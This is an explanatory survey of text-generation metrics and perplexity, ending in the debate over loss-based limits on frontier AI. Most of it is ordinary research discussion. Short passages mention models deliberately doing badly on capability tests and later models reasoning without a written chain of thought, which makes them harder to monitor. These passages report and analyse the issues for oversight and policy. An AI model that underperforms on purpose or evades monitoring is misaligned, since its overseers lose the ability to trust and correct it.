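Repeating passages changes the MAUVE score sharply but hardly affects perplexity. Reordering and splicing barely change the score, even though they damage the text and affect generative perplexity. Doubling the spaces lowers the score almost as much as discarding seven eighths of the passages, although a reader would hardly care about the extra spaces. A likely reason is that the state at the last token reflects topic and formatting better than whether the sentences belong together.

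The MAUVE score also depends on how many texts are in each set. When Franca and Tong recomputed it with 128 texts per set instead of 1,024, every trained model scored higher, and the gap between the best and worst on web text shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. The diffusion model Duo ranked fourth with 128 texts but eighth with 1,024. MAUVE scores from two papers are therefore not comparable unless both used sets of the same size.

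### Kernel Text Discrepancy

*Open CDLM* proposes Kernel Text Discrepancy, or KTD, which does without clusters and compares texts in pairs:

KTD = average k(human, human) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(human, generated)

The similarity k equals 1 for texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. The averages exclude pairs that match a text with itself. If the generator matches human writing, all three averages are about the same and cancel out. If the generator always writes the same text, the second average is 1, however good that text is.

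KTD also uses GPT-2 Large, but it keeps the internal state at every token. It measures where a text's tokens lie along 128 random directions and summarises each spread with 64 averages, which gives 8,192 numbers per text. Differences in these numbers get three quarters of the weight, and the state at the last token gets the rest. The evaluator sets the scale of k on a separate set of real texts and uses the same scale for every model.

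On the five artificial collections that had better perplexities than real text, the two measures gave these results:

| Collection | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| Copied | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| Template | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Repeated | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Stitched | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixed | 0.639 | 0.029 |

Both detect all five. The stitched and mixed collections have low KTD scores, but these are still higher than the 0.017 of an ordinary left-to-right model in the same benchmark.

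KTD is much less sensitive to rare failures. If a generator matches human text except for a fraction ε of its outputs, its expected score is ε² times what the faulty outputs would get by themselves. If one output in ten is a copy of the same article, the expected score is about 0.01 × 1.02, or 0.01. This is lower than the left-to-right model's score, although any regular user would notice the repeated article. *Open CDLM* therefore recommends counting duplicates, unusable texts and missing types of text separately.

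### Coverage and fidelity from a compressor

Franca and Tong wanted a measure that doesn't rely on a neural network's features. Their Jeffreys coding divergence uses data compression, since a compressor fitted to one kind of text needs extra bits to encode another:

1. The evaluator fits one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, then freezes both.
2. Both compressors encode 512 other human texts. The extra bits per byte that the generated-text compressor needs are the coverage gap.
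3. Both compressors encode 512 other generated texts. The extra bits per byte that the human-text compressor needs are the fidelity gap.
4. The score is the average of the two gaps.

The coverage gap estimates D(P‖G), which is large if the generator leaves out things that people write. The fidelity gap estimates the reverse, D(G‖P). It subtracts the bits that a compressor fitted to the generated text needs to encode that text, so unlike generative perplexity, it doesn't reward predictable text.

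Reporting the two gaps separately shows how models differ. The diffusion model Plaid has a coverage gap of 0.085 bits per byte and a fidelity gap of 0.075. Another diffusion model, ELF-M, has a smaller fidelity gap (0.050) but more than twice the coverage gap (0.181), so its text looks realistic but lacks some of the variety of human text. Periodic-400, the generator that repeats a fixed list of common tokens, has a coverage gap of 5.94, while no trained model exceeds 0.48.

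The compressor predicts each bit from at most the 20 bits before it, which is two or three letters, so it can check spelling and common letter sequences but not whether a sentence makes sense. Mirror scores 0.479 overall, only slightly worse than CoBit-M at 0.456, although CoBit-M writes real sentences. Franca and Tong explain that a longer memory would not help much, because 512 texts contain too few examples of each longer sequence.

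### GroupEval

GroupEval, from *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, uses a language model as a judge instead of features or compressors. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives eight outputs from one generator in random order and isn't told which generator wrote them. It gives each text 0, 1 or 2 points each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from repetition or breakdown. Unusable texts get no points. The quality score is the average total, rescaled to 0–10. The judge also sorts the usable texts into kinds. A new topic, purpose, genre or structure makes a new kind, but a paraphrase or a change of names doesn't. Semantic entropy uses a similar grouping, but for answers to one question rather than whole texts.

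The diversity score is calculated from the sorted groups:

diversity = 10 × (V/n) × H / log n

Here n is the number of texts, V is the number of usable ones, and H is the entropy of the kinds among them. With eight texts of two kinds in equal shares, H is log 2. Since log 8 is three times log 2, the score is 10/3, or 3.33. Other groups of eight score as follows:

| Group | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Eight alike | 0 |
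| Seven of one kind, one of another | 1.81 |
| Four of one kind, four of another | 3.33 |
| Four different kinds and four unusable texts | 3.33 |
| Eight different kinds | 10 |

A generator that alternates between two texts can therefore never score above 3.33. MDLM scores between 6 and 9 with 16 or more sampling steps.

A group of eight is too small to show how many kinds of text a generator can write. A generator that picked at random from just 1,000 texts, all on different subjects, would produce eight different texts about 97% of the time and score close to 10. GroupEval detects severe repetition, but a high score doesn't mean that a generator covers the range of human writing.

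### A large lead in perplexity without better text

Amin and colleagues used GroupEval to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct. They judged 40 outputs per model and setting, with standard sampling and with a sharpened version using a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit random numbers. The third column shows how many times higher MDLM's generative perplexity was.

| Steps | Sampling | Perplexity ratio | Quality, MDLM / DiDi | Diversity, MDLM / DiDi |
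|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Standard | 4.58 | 3.77 / 3.77 | 6.88 / 4.27 |
| 16 | Sharpened | 2.33 | 4.34 / 3.16 | 6.61 / 1.96 |
| 64 | Standard | 3.78 | 4.30 / 4.09 | 8.02 / 5.27 |
| 64 | Sharpened | 2.19 | 4.64 / 4.23 | 9.24 / 7.45 |
| 256 | Standard | 3.49 | 5.70 / 4.20 | 8.70 / 6.59 |
| 256 | Sharpened | 1.76 | 5.41 / 4.69 | 9.27 / 6.23 |
| 1,024 | Standard | 3.31 | 5.09 / 4.33 | 7.85 / 5.24 |
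| 1,024 | Sharpened | 1.48 | 5.53 / 4.47 | 9.30 / 7.08 |

Scoring with Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, gave results consistent with those from GPT-2 Large, so the older scorer's age doesn't explain them. Across both scorers, DiDi-Instruct scored better by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. But the judge never rated its quality higher, and it rated its output less varied in all eight comparisons.

The result for quality is weaker than it looks in the table. Only two of the eight differences are clearly larger than chance would explain, so we can safely conclude only that the lead in perplexity brought no visible gain in quality. The result for diversity depends partly on the judge. In separate runs with standard sampling, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the two models almost equally for diversity, giving DiDi-Instruct between 8.4 and 9.7 and MDLM between 8.8 and 9.9. GPT-5.6 Terra rated MDLM clearly more diverse at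 64 steps and above. At 16 steps, both judges rated DiDi-Instruct's quality higher.

### Worse predictions, better text

Held-out loss can mislead in a similar way. When Amin and colleagues lowered MDLM's temperature from 1 to 0.9, its loss on human text rose in all 15 combinations of three training checkpoints and five step counts. The increase was 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token, equivalent to a perplexity 4 to 7% higher. But the judge's ratings rose with sharpened sampling. At 16 steps, the share of unusable outputs fell from 13.3% to 6.6%, while quality rose from 3.85 to 4.36 and diversity from 6.00 to 7.57. Sharpened sampling with 256 steps also beat standard sampling with 1,024 on quality under all five judges the researchers tried.

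They explain that a diffusion model fills in several positions at once and draws each token independently of the others. When prompted for a city with a two-word name, it may combine the "New" of New York with the "Angeles" of Los Angeles, even if its prediction for each position is perfect.

A smaller example shows why sharpening can help. Suppose two bits agree 70% of the time in the real data, and the model fills them in over two steps. Half the time, it fills in both bits in the same step, and they agree only by chance, in 50% of those cases. Otherwise, it fills in one bit first and can use it to predict the other, so they agree in 70% of those cases. Overall, the bits agree only 60% of the time. If the model exaggerates and makes the second bit match the first in 90% of the cases where it fills them in separately, those predictions are wrong, but overall agreement rises to 70%, as in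 the real data.

Amin and colleagues proved that a temperature of 1 is almost never the best choice for a perfect model that fills in tokens in parallel. A lower temperature was better in 279 of 280 small random examples, but they did not prove that it always is. The proof doesn't establish how much of MDLM's improvement comes from this effect. The argument doesn't apply to left-to-right models, for which a temperature of 1 is exactly right if the model's predictions are exactly right.

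### How published models change places

Franca and Tong applied six set-level measures to 1,024 texts from each of twelve trained models, eleven of them diffusion models. The measures were MAUVE, the coding divergence, another measure based on GPT-2 Large features, and three that compare GPT-2 gradients, handcrafted text features, and short character sequences, respectively. The table is sorted by average rank among 16 generators, including the four untrained ones, on these six measures. The last column is based on people's comparisons of short excerpts.

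| Model | Generative perplexity | Average rank | MAUVE | Coding divergence | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 2.58 | 0.925 | 0.113 | 1511 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 2.83 | 0.871 | 0.136 | 1495 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 4.00 | 0.896 | 0.080 | 1594 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.08 | 0.827 | 0.117 | 1406 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 5.17 | 0.818 | 0.179 | 1552 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 5.33 | 0.780 | 0.119 | 1349 |
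| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.67 | 0.862 | 0.115 | 1628 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 6.00 | 0.609 | 0.140 | 1451 |
| SDTT | 54.4 | 8.33 | 0.587 | 0.159 | 1528 |
| FLM | 62.8 | 10.17 | 0.396 | 0.209 | 1502 |
| FMLM | 45.1 | 11.50 | 0.343 | 0.260 | 1470 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 12.00 | 0.307 | 0.456 | 1459 |

CoBit-M drops from first place on perplexity to last, and MDLM rises from last to fourth. Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps lowered its perplexity below that of human text but moved its output further from human text on the handcrafted features. All four untrained generators scored 0.01 or less on MAUVE.

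The average rank is a rough summary because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. On the second measure based on GPT-2 Large features, six models score between 368.8 and 372.2, while CoBit-M scores 716.3. A difference of one place can therefore reflect a very small or a very large difference in score. Four models came first on at least one measure.

The order also depends on how the models generate their text. *Open CDLM* gives MDLM a MAUVE score of 0.640 and Duo 0.855, which reverses their order in the table. Its MDLM samples have a generative perplexity of 42.25 and a unigram entropy of 5.28, whereas Franca and Tong measured 110.5 and 5.64. Rounding error in 32-bit sampling would explain most of this difference, since Amin and colleagues got a generative perplexity of 42.5 for MDLM with 32-bit random numbers and 107.1 with 64-bit ones. If so, part of the disagreement comes from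 the sampler and would remain even with a better measure.

### The choice of features matters more than the formula

MAUVE and KTD can detect only the differences that remain after text is converted into numbers. Franca and Tong tested how much this matters by combining five networks for computing these numbers with four formulas for comparing them, including MAUVE and a kernel measure. With the same network, the four formulas ranked the generators almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the network changed some generators' ranks considerably. ELF-M, for example, went from second place to ninth.

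MAUVE and KTD both get their features from GPT-2 Large, though KTD uses more of them, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement between MAUVE and the coding divergence is better evidence because they share few weaknesses.

### How far anyone has checked the judges against people

Model judges remove the need to choose features but have their own biases. Franca and Tong had four language models compare pairs of full-length texts, and showed every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour a particular position. MiniMax-M3 declined to pick a winner in 93% of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts as bad, and it ranked random common words above most trained models. Nemotron-3-Ultra declined in only 22% and ranked the four untrained generators last. But it did not take the rest of the set into account when rating texts, so CoBit-M came third despite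 its repetitive output.

Nine people then made 300 usable comparisons of 35-word excerpts from the trained models and real web text. Nemotron's ranking of the twelve models had a correlation of 0.67 with theirs. The correlation for generative perplexity, calculated from the published scores, was almost the same, at 0.66. The judge's advantage over perplexity on these models was that it rejected gibberish. The average rank on the six set-level measures has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the human ratings, but this doesn't count against those measures, because someone who reads two excerpts can't see how varied a set is.

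The human study is small, with fewer than 50 comparisons for each model, and 35 words are too few to judge whether a text is coherent. The raters even preferred Plaid and ELF-M to real web text.

GroupEval has less human evidence behind it. Amin and colleagues checked a variant of its quality score on mathematics and programming problems, where the judge saw neither the answers nor the tests. A correct solution got a higher score than an incorrect one 91% of the time in mathematics and 96% in programming. However, the judge was told to consider whether the solution seemed right, and judging a proof-like answer differs from judging a web page. No comparable check exists for sorting texts into kinds, where the judges agree least. Across ten settings of MDLM, the correlations between pairs of judges were 0.90 to 0.95 for quality but only 0.48 to 0.90 for diversity. At 16 steps or more, GPT-5.6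 Luna classed all eight texts as different in at least two thirds of the groups, so its diversity scores left little room to tell generators apart.

### Living without a single number

Generative perplexity requires one run of an old model and produces one figure. The alternatives require more work, and researchers haven't agreed on which to use. Franca and Tong's comparison used models as judges and took 16,560 matches, and they recommend reporting seven figures for each generator. Amin and colleagues keep quality and diversity separate because a combined score would hide whether a generator writes good but similar texts or varied but weak ones.

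When generators are scored on several measures, one is often better on some and worse on others. Combining the scores into a single number requires choosing how much variety is worth a given loss of quality. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, avoid that choice by leaving some pairs of generators unranked. In their method, one generator beats another only if its average combined score is at least as high under every way of combining the scores that respects their order, and strictly higher under some. If which generator does better depends on how the scores are weighted, neither beats the other. The method then lists the generators that no other generator beats.

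The researchers tried this on 50 prompts, each with one human continuation and five by a seven-billion-parameter model that used different sampling procedures. Two of the researchers rated the continuations blind, and an automatic score combined perplexity, diversity and coherence. No sampling procedure beat the human continuations. This result would remain statistically significant if one of the 50 prompts were unrepresentative, but not if more than one were.

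## How well perplexity tracks what models can do

Most people who train language models want them to do something other than predict text, such as transcribe speech, write code or answer questions. Held-out perplexity helps them choose a model only if models that predict text better also do these tasks better. Speech researchers tested this first because they had a clear measure of success, the word error rate. This is the number of words that a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

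In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld built more than thirty varied language models and compared their perplexities with their word error rates. The two measures correlated very closely for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, when the training text was similar in kind to the test text. The correlation was much weaker across other types of model.

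This may be because a recogniser has to choose between words that sound alike, so the probabilities of the wrong candidates matter as much as that of the right one. Suppose a speaker says "their" and the language model gives it a probability of 0.1. The model steers the recogniser towards the right word if it gives "there" 0.01, but towards the wrong one if it gives "there" 0.3. Perplexity is the same in both cases. Models built in the same way probably treat the wrong candidates similarly, in which case the probability of the correct word is enough to rank the models.

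Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tried two ways to improve on perplexity. They extended it with information about the alternatives, and they imitated a recogniser by generating artificial sets of competing words. Both approaches predicted the error rate better than perplexity did when the models were of different types, but neither was accurate enough to replace running a real recogniser.

### Benchmark scores of base models

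Modern base models resemble the favourable case in that test, since most are transformers with the same training objective. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, over the course of training. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity strongly predicted how well a model answered after seeing a few examples in its prompt. A small model late in training and a large one early in training did about equally well if their perplexities were equal, so perplexity predicted performance better than size or computing power did.

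*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to models from different developers, comparing about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Because the models used different tokenizers, the researchers divided each model's total surprisal by the number of characters. The average benchmark scores fell almost on a straight line when plotted against this figure.

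A correlation over such a wide range of models is little evidence that perplexity can rank close competitors. If benchmark scores run from 20 to 80 and typically fall 3 points from the trend line, the correlation is nearly perfect, but two models predicted to score one point apart will often come out in the wrong order. This may be why perplexity did so much worse in the long-context experiments described earlier, where 26 models of similar size and identical training data differed only in details of design.

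Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models that predict equally well can differ in how well they perform other tasks. They trained models on simplified data until the loss reached its known minimum. Training for longer, using a larger model or changing the training algorithm still improved performance on other tasks, even though the loss could go no lower. This can happen because two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways, some of which are more useful for a new task. Because the data were simplified, we can't tell from these experiments how large the effect is in ordinary models.

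Failures can also be too rare to show up in an average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* tests Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on copying either a row of zeros or the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows got longer, the log-perplexities of the two copies moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. The measurements were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

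### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of this kind about the strongest models because the leading companies kept their losses secret. On 22 November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 data points for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before and 14% a year after. By this fit, log-perplexity fell further between February and November 2026 than in the previous three years.

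Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although models became far more useful in that time. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, above all from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted towards whatever earned a high score. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

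The shape of the curve may be misleading for several reasons. The steep part is based on only some of the 13 models, and the dates are mostly release dates, so a delay between training a model and releasing it would change the slope. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer's larger vocabulary tends to raise the loss per token, so an uncorrected curve would hide some earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small.

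Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is more impressed by the curve. He stresses that log-perplexity does not measure success at tasks, but finds it fascinating that it still correlates so well with perceived performance. In his account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to real work. He would also like to see the losses plotted against the computing power used in training, to help show whether the gains came from larger training runs or better methods.

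### The argument from compression

Pachocki's case for perplexity starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to encode each token in about as many bits as the token's surprisal, and a second copy of the model can decode the result, like the identical twin in Shannon's experiment. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses the text into a smaller file.

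Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large body of data. For instance, a model that has learned what a function does can better predict the code that calls it. If Pachocki is right, a compressor has to learn about whatever the text describes to keep improving, and the loss tracks a broad range of abilities. The loss also can't be saturated the way a test with a maximum score can.

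Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, but there is no such proof linking compression to intelligence. A bit saved by learning a codebase's house style shortens the file as much as a bit saved by understanding an algorithm. Studies like those by Xia and Huang support the link for base models by comparing losses with test results, so the argument still depends on such tests. The loss also doesn't indicate which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

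### A proposal for shared limits

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to slow down together. Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to define than a limit on loss, but it becomes less effective as training methods keep getting more efficient. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit on computing power set above that figure would not have affected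 those models. A limit on loss covers both more computing power and better methods, because either one lowers the loss.

Pachocki concedes three weaknesses, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, lists from Kaplan's summary:

- The loss depends on arbitrary choices of test data and tokenizer.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, in theory or in practice.
- It may be too far removed from what matters in practice.

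The second follows from the entropy term in cross-entropy, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, so a fall of 0.1 in the loss might close a small part of the remaining gap or most of it, and a regulator could not tell which from the loss alone.

### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to 机器之心, the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. Loss and capability improved together in the November model, which has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

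Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after its pretraining, and he considers it a far better measure of capability than total training compute. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability but almost no change in loss. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article written by Anthropic's own model Claude, reproduces these examples from his reply:

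| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Other sources support the most striking comparison, between GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for the two models, 127 and 149, and describes their losses as roughly equal. A separate index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, gives similar scores for o1 and o3, at 142.7 and 147.1. The best reasoning models have advanced by about 14 points a year on that index. If the two scales are comparable, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier, at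 practically the same loss.

Part of this result is true by definition. OpenAI and Anthropic measure the loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so two products that share a base model have the same loss however different their later training. The comparison therefore shows how much a developer can add after that point, not that prediction is unimportant.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both chat models without the extra training that makes a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and would compress the same code into a file about 3% smaller, and it scores 10 points higher. Lower loss therefore went with greater ability between these two similarly trained models. But o3, a reasoning model, scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss, so ranking the three by loss would put the strongest model second.

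### Why the two companies' curves have different heights

Kaplan's article shows both companies' curves, but readers can't tell from them which company's models predict better. Each company measures the loss on its own code, as oaoage explains, and one codebase may be more repetitive than the other. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the companies use different units.

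The difference in units also limits comparisons between the slopes. If one company reported the loss per token and the other per byte, the first company's losses would be several times larger, and so would their yearly falls. A change in slope within one curve is safer to compare. If the loss begins to fall seven times as fast, it does so in any unit, provided the company uses the same text and unit throughout.

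Comparing the heights would require every developer to report bits per byte on the same held-out text. To keep that text out of training data, someone would have to hold it privately, and every developer would have to trust them with access to its base models.

### How a developer could get around a limit

Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game, because a company could raise its reported loss without making the model any weaker. A developer under a limit would want its model to look worse than it is, unlike most people who game benchmarks.

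Suppose a developer adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary and trains the model to give it half the probability at every position. This halves the probability of every real token, which raises the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, and doubles the perplexity. That would cancel more than four years of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Yet the developer could restore the original predictions exactly by deleting the token and doubling the other probabilities.

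An auditor would notice such a crude trick at once, but subtler tricks would be harder to prove. Oaoage mentions that training structure and evaluation format can both shift the number. For example, a company might move much of its code data from pretraining to a later stage. Its base model would then look worse on held-out code even though the finished product was just as good, and the company could give plausible technical reasons for the change. Kaplan acknowledges that developers can also game capability scores by making a model do badly on tests, but he thinks they would lose more by doing so.

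His third objection, which applies to honest developers too, is that a limit on pretraining loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz shares this worry and believes reinforcement learning reliably makes models less aligned with what people want. He is less convinced by the alignment scores Kaplan presents as evidence, and according to oaoage, Kaplan himself calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

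Better pretraining also has a safety drawback, however. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that when a base model has lower perplexity, the finished model tends to be better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, so a model that can do more without it is harder to monitor. If this is right, a limit on loss would reduce one danger while pushing companies towards another, and which matters more is an open question.

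Kaplan proposes using several measures together. Oaoage lists three that Anthropic intends to track: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also refers to loss "and other measurements", so the two differ mainly over how much weight to give the loss.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

How much a limit would achieve depends on how fast models improve at the same perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. For each, he computed the base model's log-perplexity, corrected for its tokenizer, on texts that appeared after all the models' training data had been collected.

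He then fitted a linear formula:

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here the capability score is Epoch AI's index for the finished reasoning model. The coefficient of interest, c, is the yearly gain for models whose base models predict equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same era, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

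If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so improvements that now take a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov points out that this doesn't make the proposal a bad one, since half speed may be better than full speed, or even the right speed.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, but it uses both perplexity and release date. Later models usually have lower perplexity, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 19 models. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. This weakens one criticism of OpenAI's curve, that it makes recent models look better because developers now train them on more code. The estimate changed more when Ivanov restricted the analysis to a single developer's models, but the error bars still included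 52% in every case.

Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, and Kaplan's examples suggest that gains at a fixed loss can be faster there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher at nearly the same loss. That is about 15 points a year, or twice Ivanov's figure. But Kaplan chose his examples to make this point, and they come from the period when companies first applied reinforcement learning on a large scale, which may have brought one-time gains.

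The estimate also describes a period without a limit, when developers could freely improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move money and researchers to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer. Progress at a fixed perplexity would then probably speed up, so Ivanov treats a halving as the most a limit could achieve. His estimate also leaves out developers who artificially raise their models' perplexity. He notes that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable.

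## Why perplexity stayed in use

Researchers knew some of perplexity's weaknesses from the start, and speech researchers had documented more by 1998. They kept using it anyway, and some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

### The training loss doubles as a score

Perplexity is calculated directly from the loss that pretraining minimises, so developers can score a model without writing questions, labelling answers or judging outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained their models to minimise this loss and also used it as their "principal performance metric". By their estimate, scoring a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so a held-out test of a million tokens takes very little computation compared with a training run of trillions.

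However, held-out text from the training corpus can be a poor guide for choosing training settings. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the batch size (the amount of text per step) for a new model. Yandex first predicted the best settings from the loss on held-out text. It then tested the prediction by halving the batch size and adjusting the learning rate to match, which should not have helped if the prediction was right. The change improved results on ten of 59 benchmarks and worsened them on one, while chance alone would produce about three significant differences.

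Yandex then ranked models by loss and by average benchmark score. When Yandex measured the loss on held-out training documents, the two rankings had an agreement score of 42%. If that is the share of pairs in the same order, guessing would reach 50%. Agreement rose to between 87% and 94% on selected code, web pages and benchmark data, and the learning rate predicted from these texts was about 60% higher. But Yandex chose the code because loss on it ranked models similarly to programming benchmarks, so part of the improvement came from that selection. Yandex also needed benchmark scores to find a good test text, although the loss was supposed to replace them.

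### Small models and scaling laws

A better reason is that perplexity registers progress in models that still fail every test. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gives each of them the same probability:

| Probability per token | Perplexity of the answer | Chance of writing the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10.7% |
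| 0.95 | 1.05 | 59.9% |

The first step brings the largest fall in perplexity, but a test that only counts correct answers would miss it.

Accuracy is often a poor way to compare small models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly random accuracy for small and medium-sized models on tests of arithmetic, trivia and programming, so it measures the bits per byte of the correct answer, which still separates better models from worse ones. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes for three models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy often fluctuated too much to show which batch size was best. Bits per byte gave smoother curves, and wherever a curve had a clear minimum, it agreed with the minimum for held-out loss.

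Because the loss changes smoothly, researchers can fit a formula to small models and use it to predict larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or 0.95. A model with a loss of 3 nats, for example, would improve to about 2.85, and its perplexity would fall from 20 to 17. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and computing power, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

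These formulas influenced how developers spent their money. For a developer with 100 times the computing power, the 2020 advice was to make the model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, which here means tenfold. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that used as much computing power as the older Gopher, which has 280 billion, but learned from four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where it averaged 67.5%. In this case, a decision based on loss also improved performance on tasks.

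The disagreement between the two studies also shows that a smooth measure does not guarantee a correct law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for much of the trouble with small models. They fitted the form of the law that is now most common:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size was not enough to estimate a usable law. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models need this much tuning because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

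Even after careful tuning, predictions far beyond the tested sizes were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent sets of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E, which makes up almost all of the loss at very large scales, differed widely.

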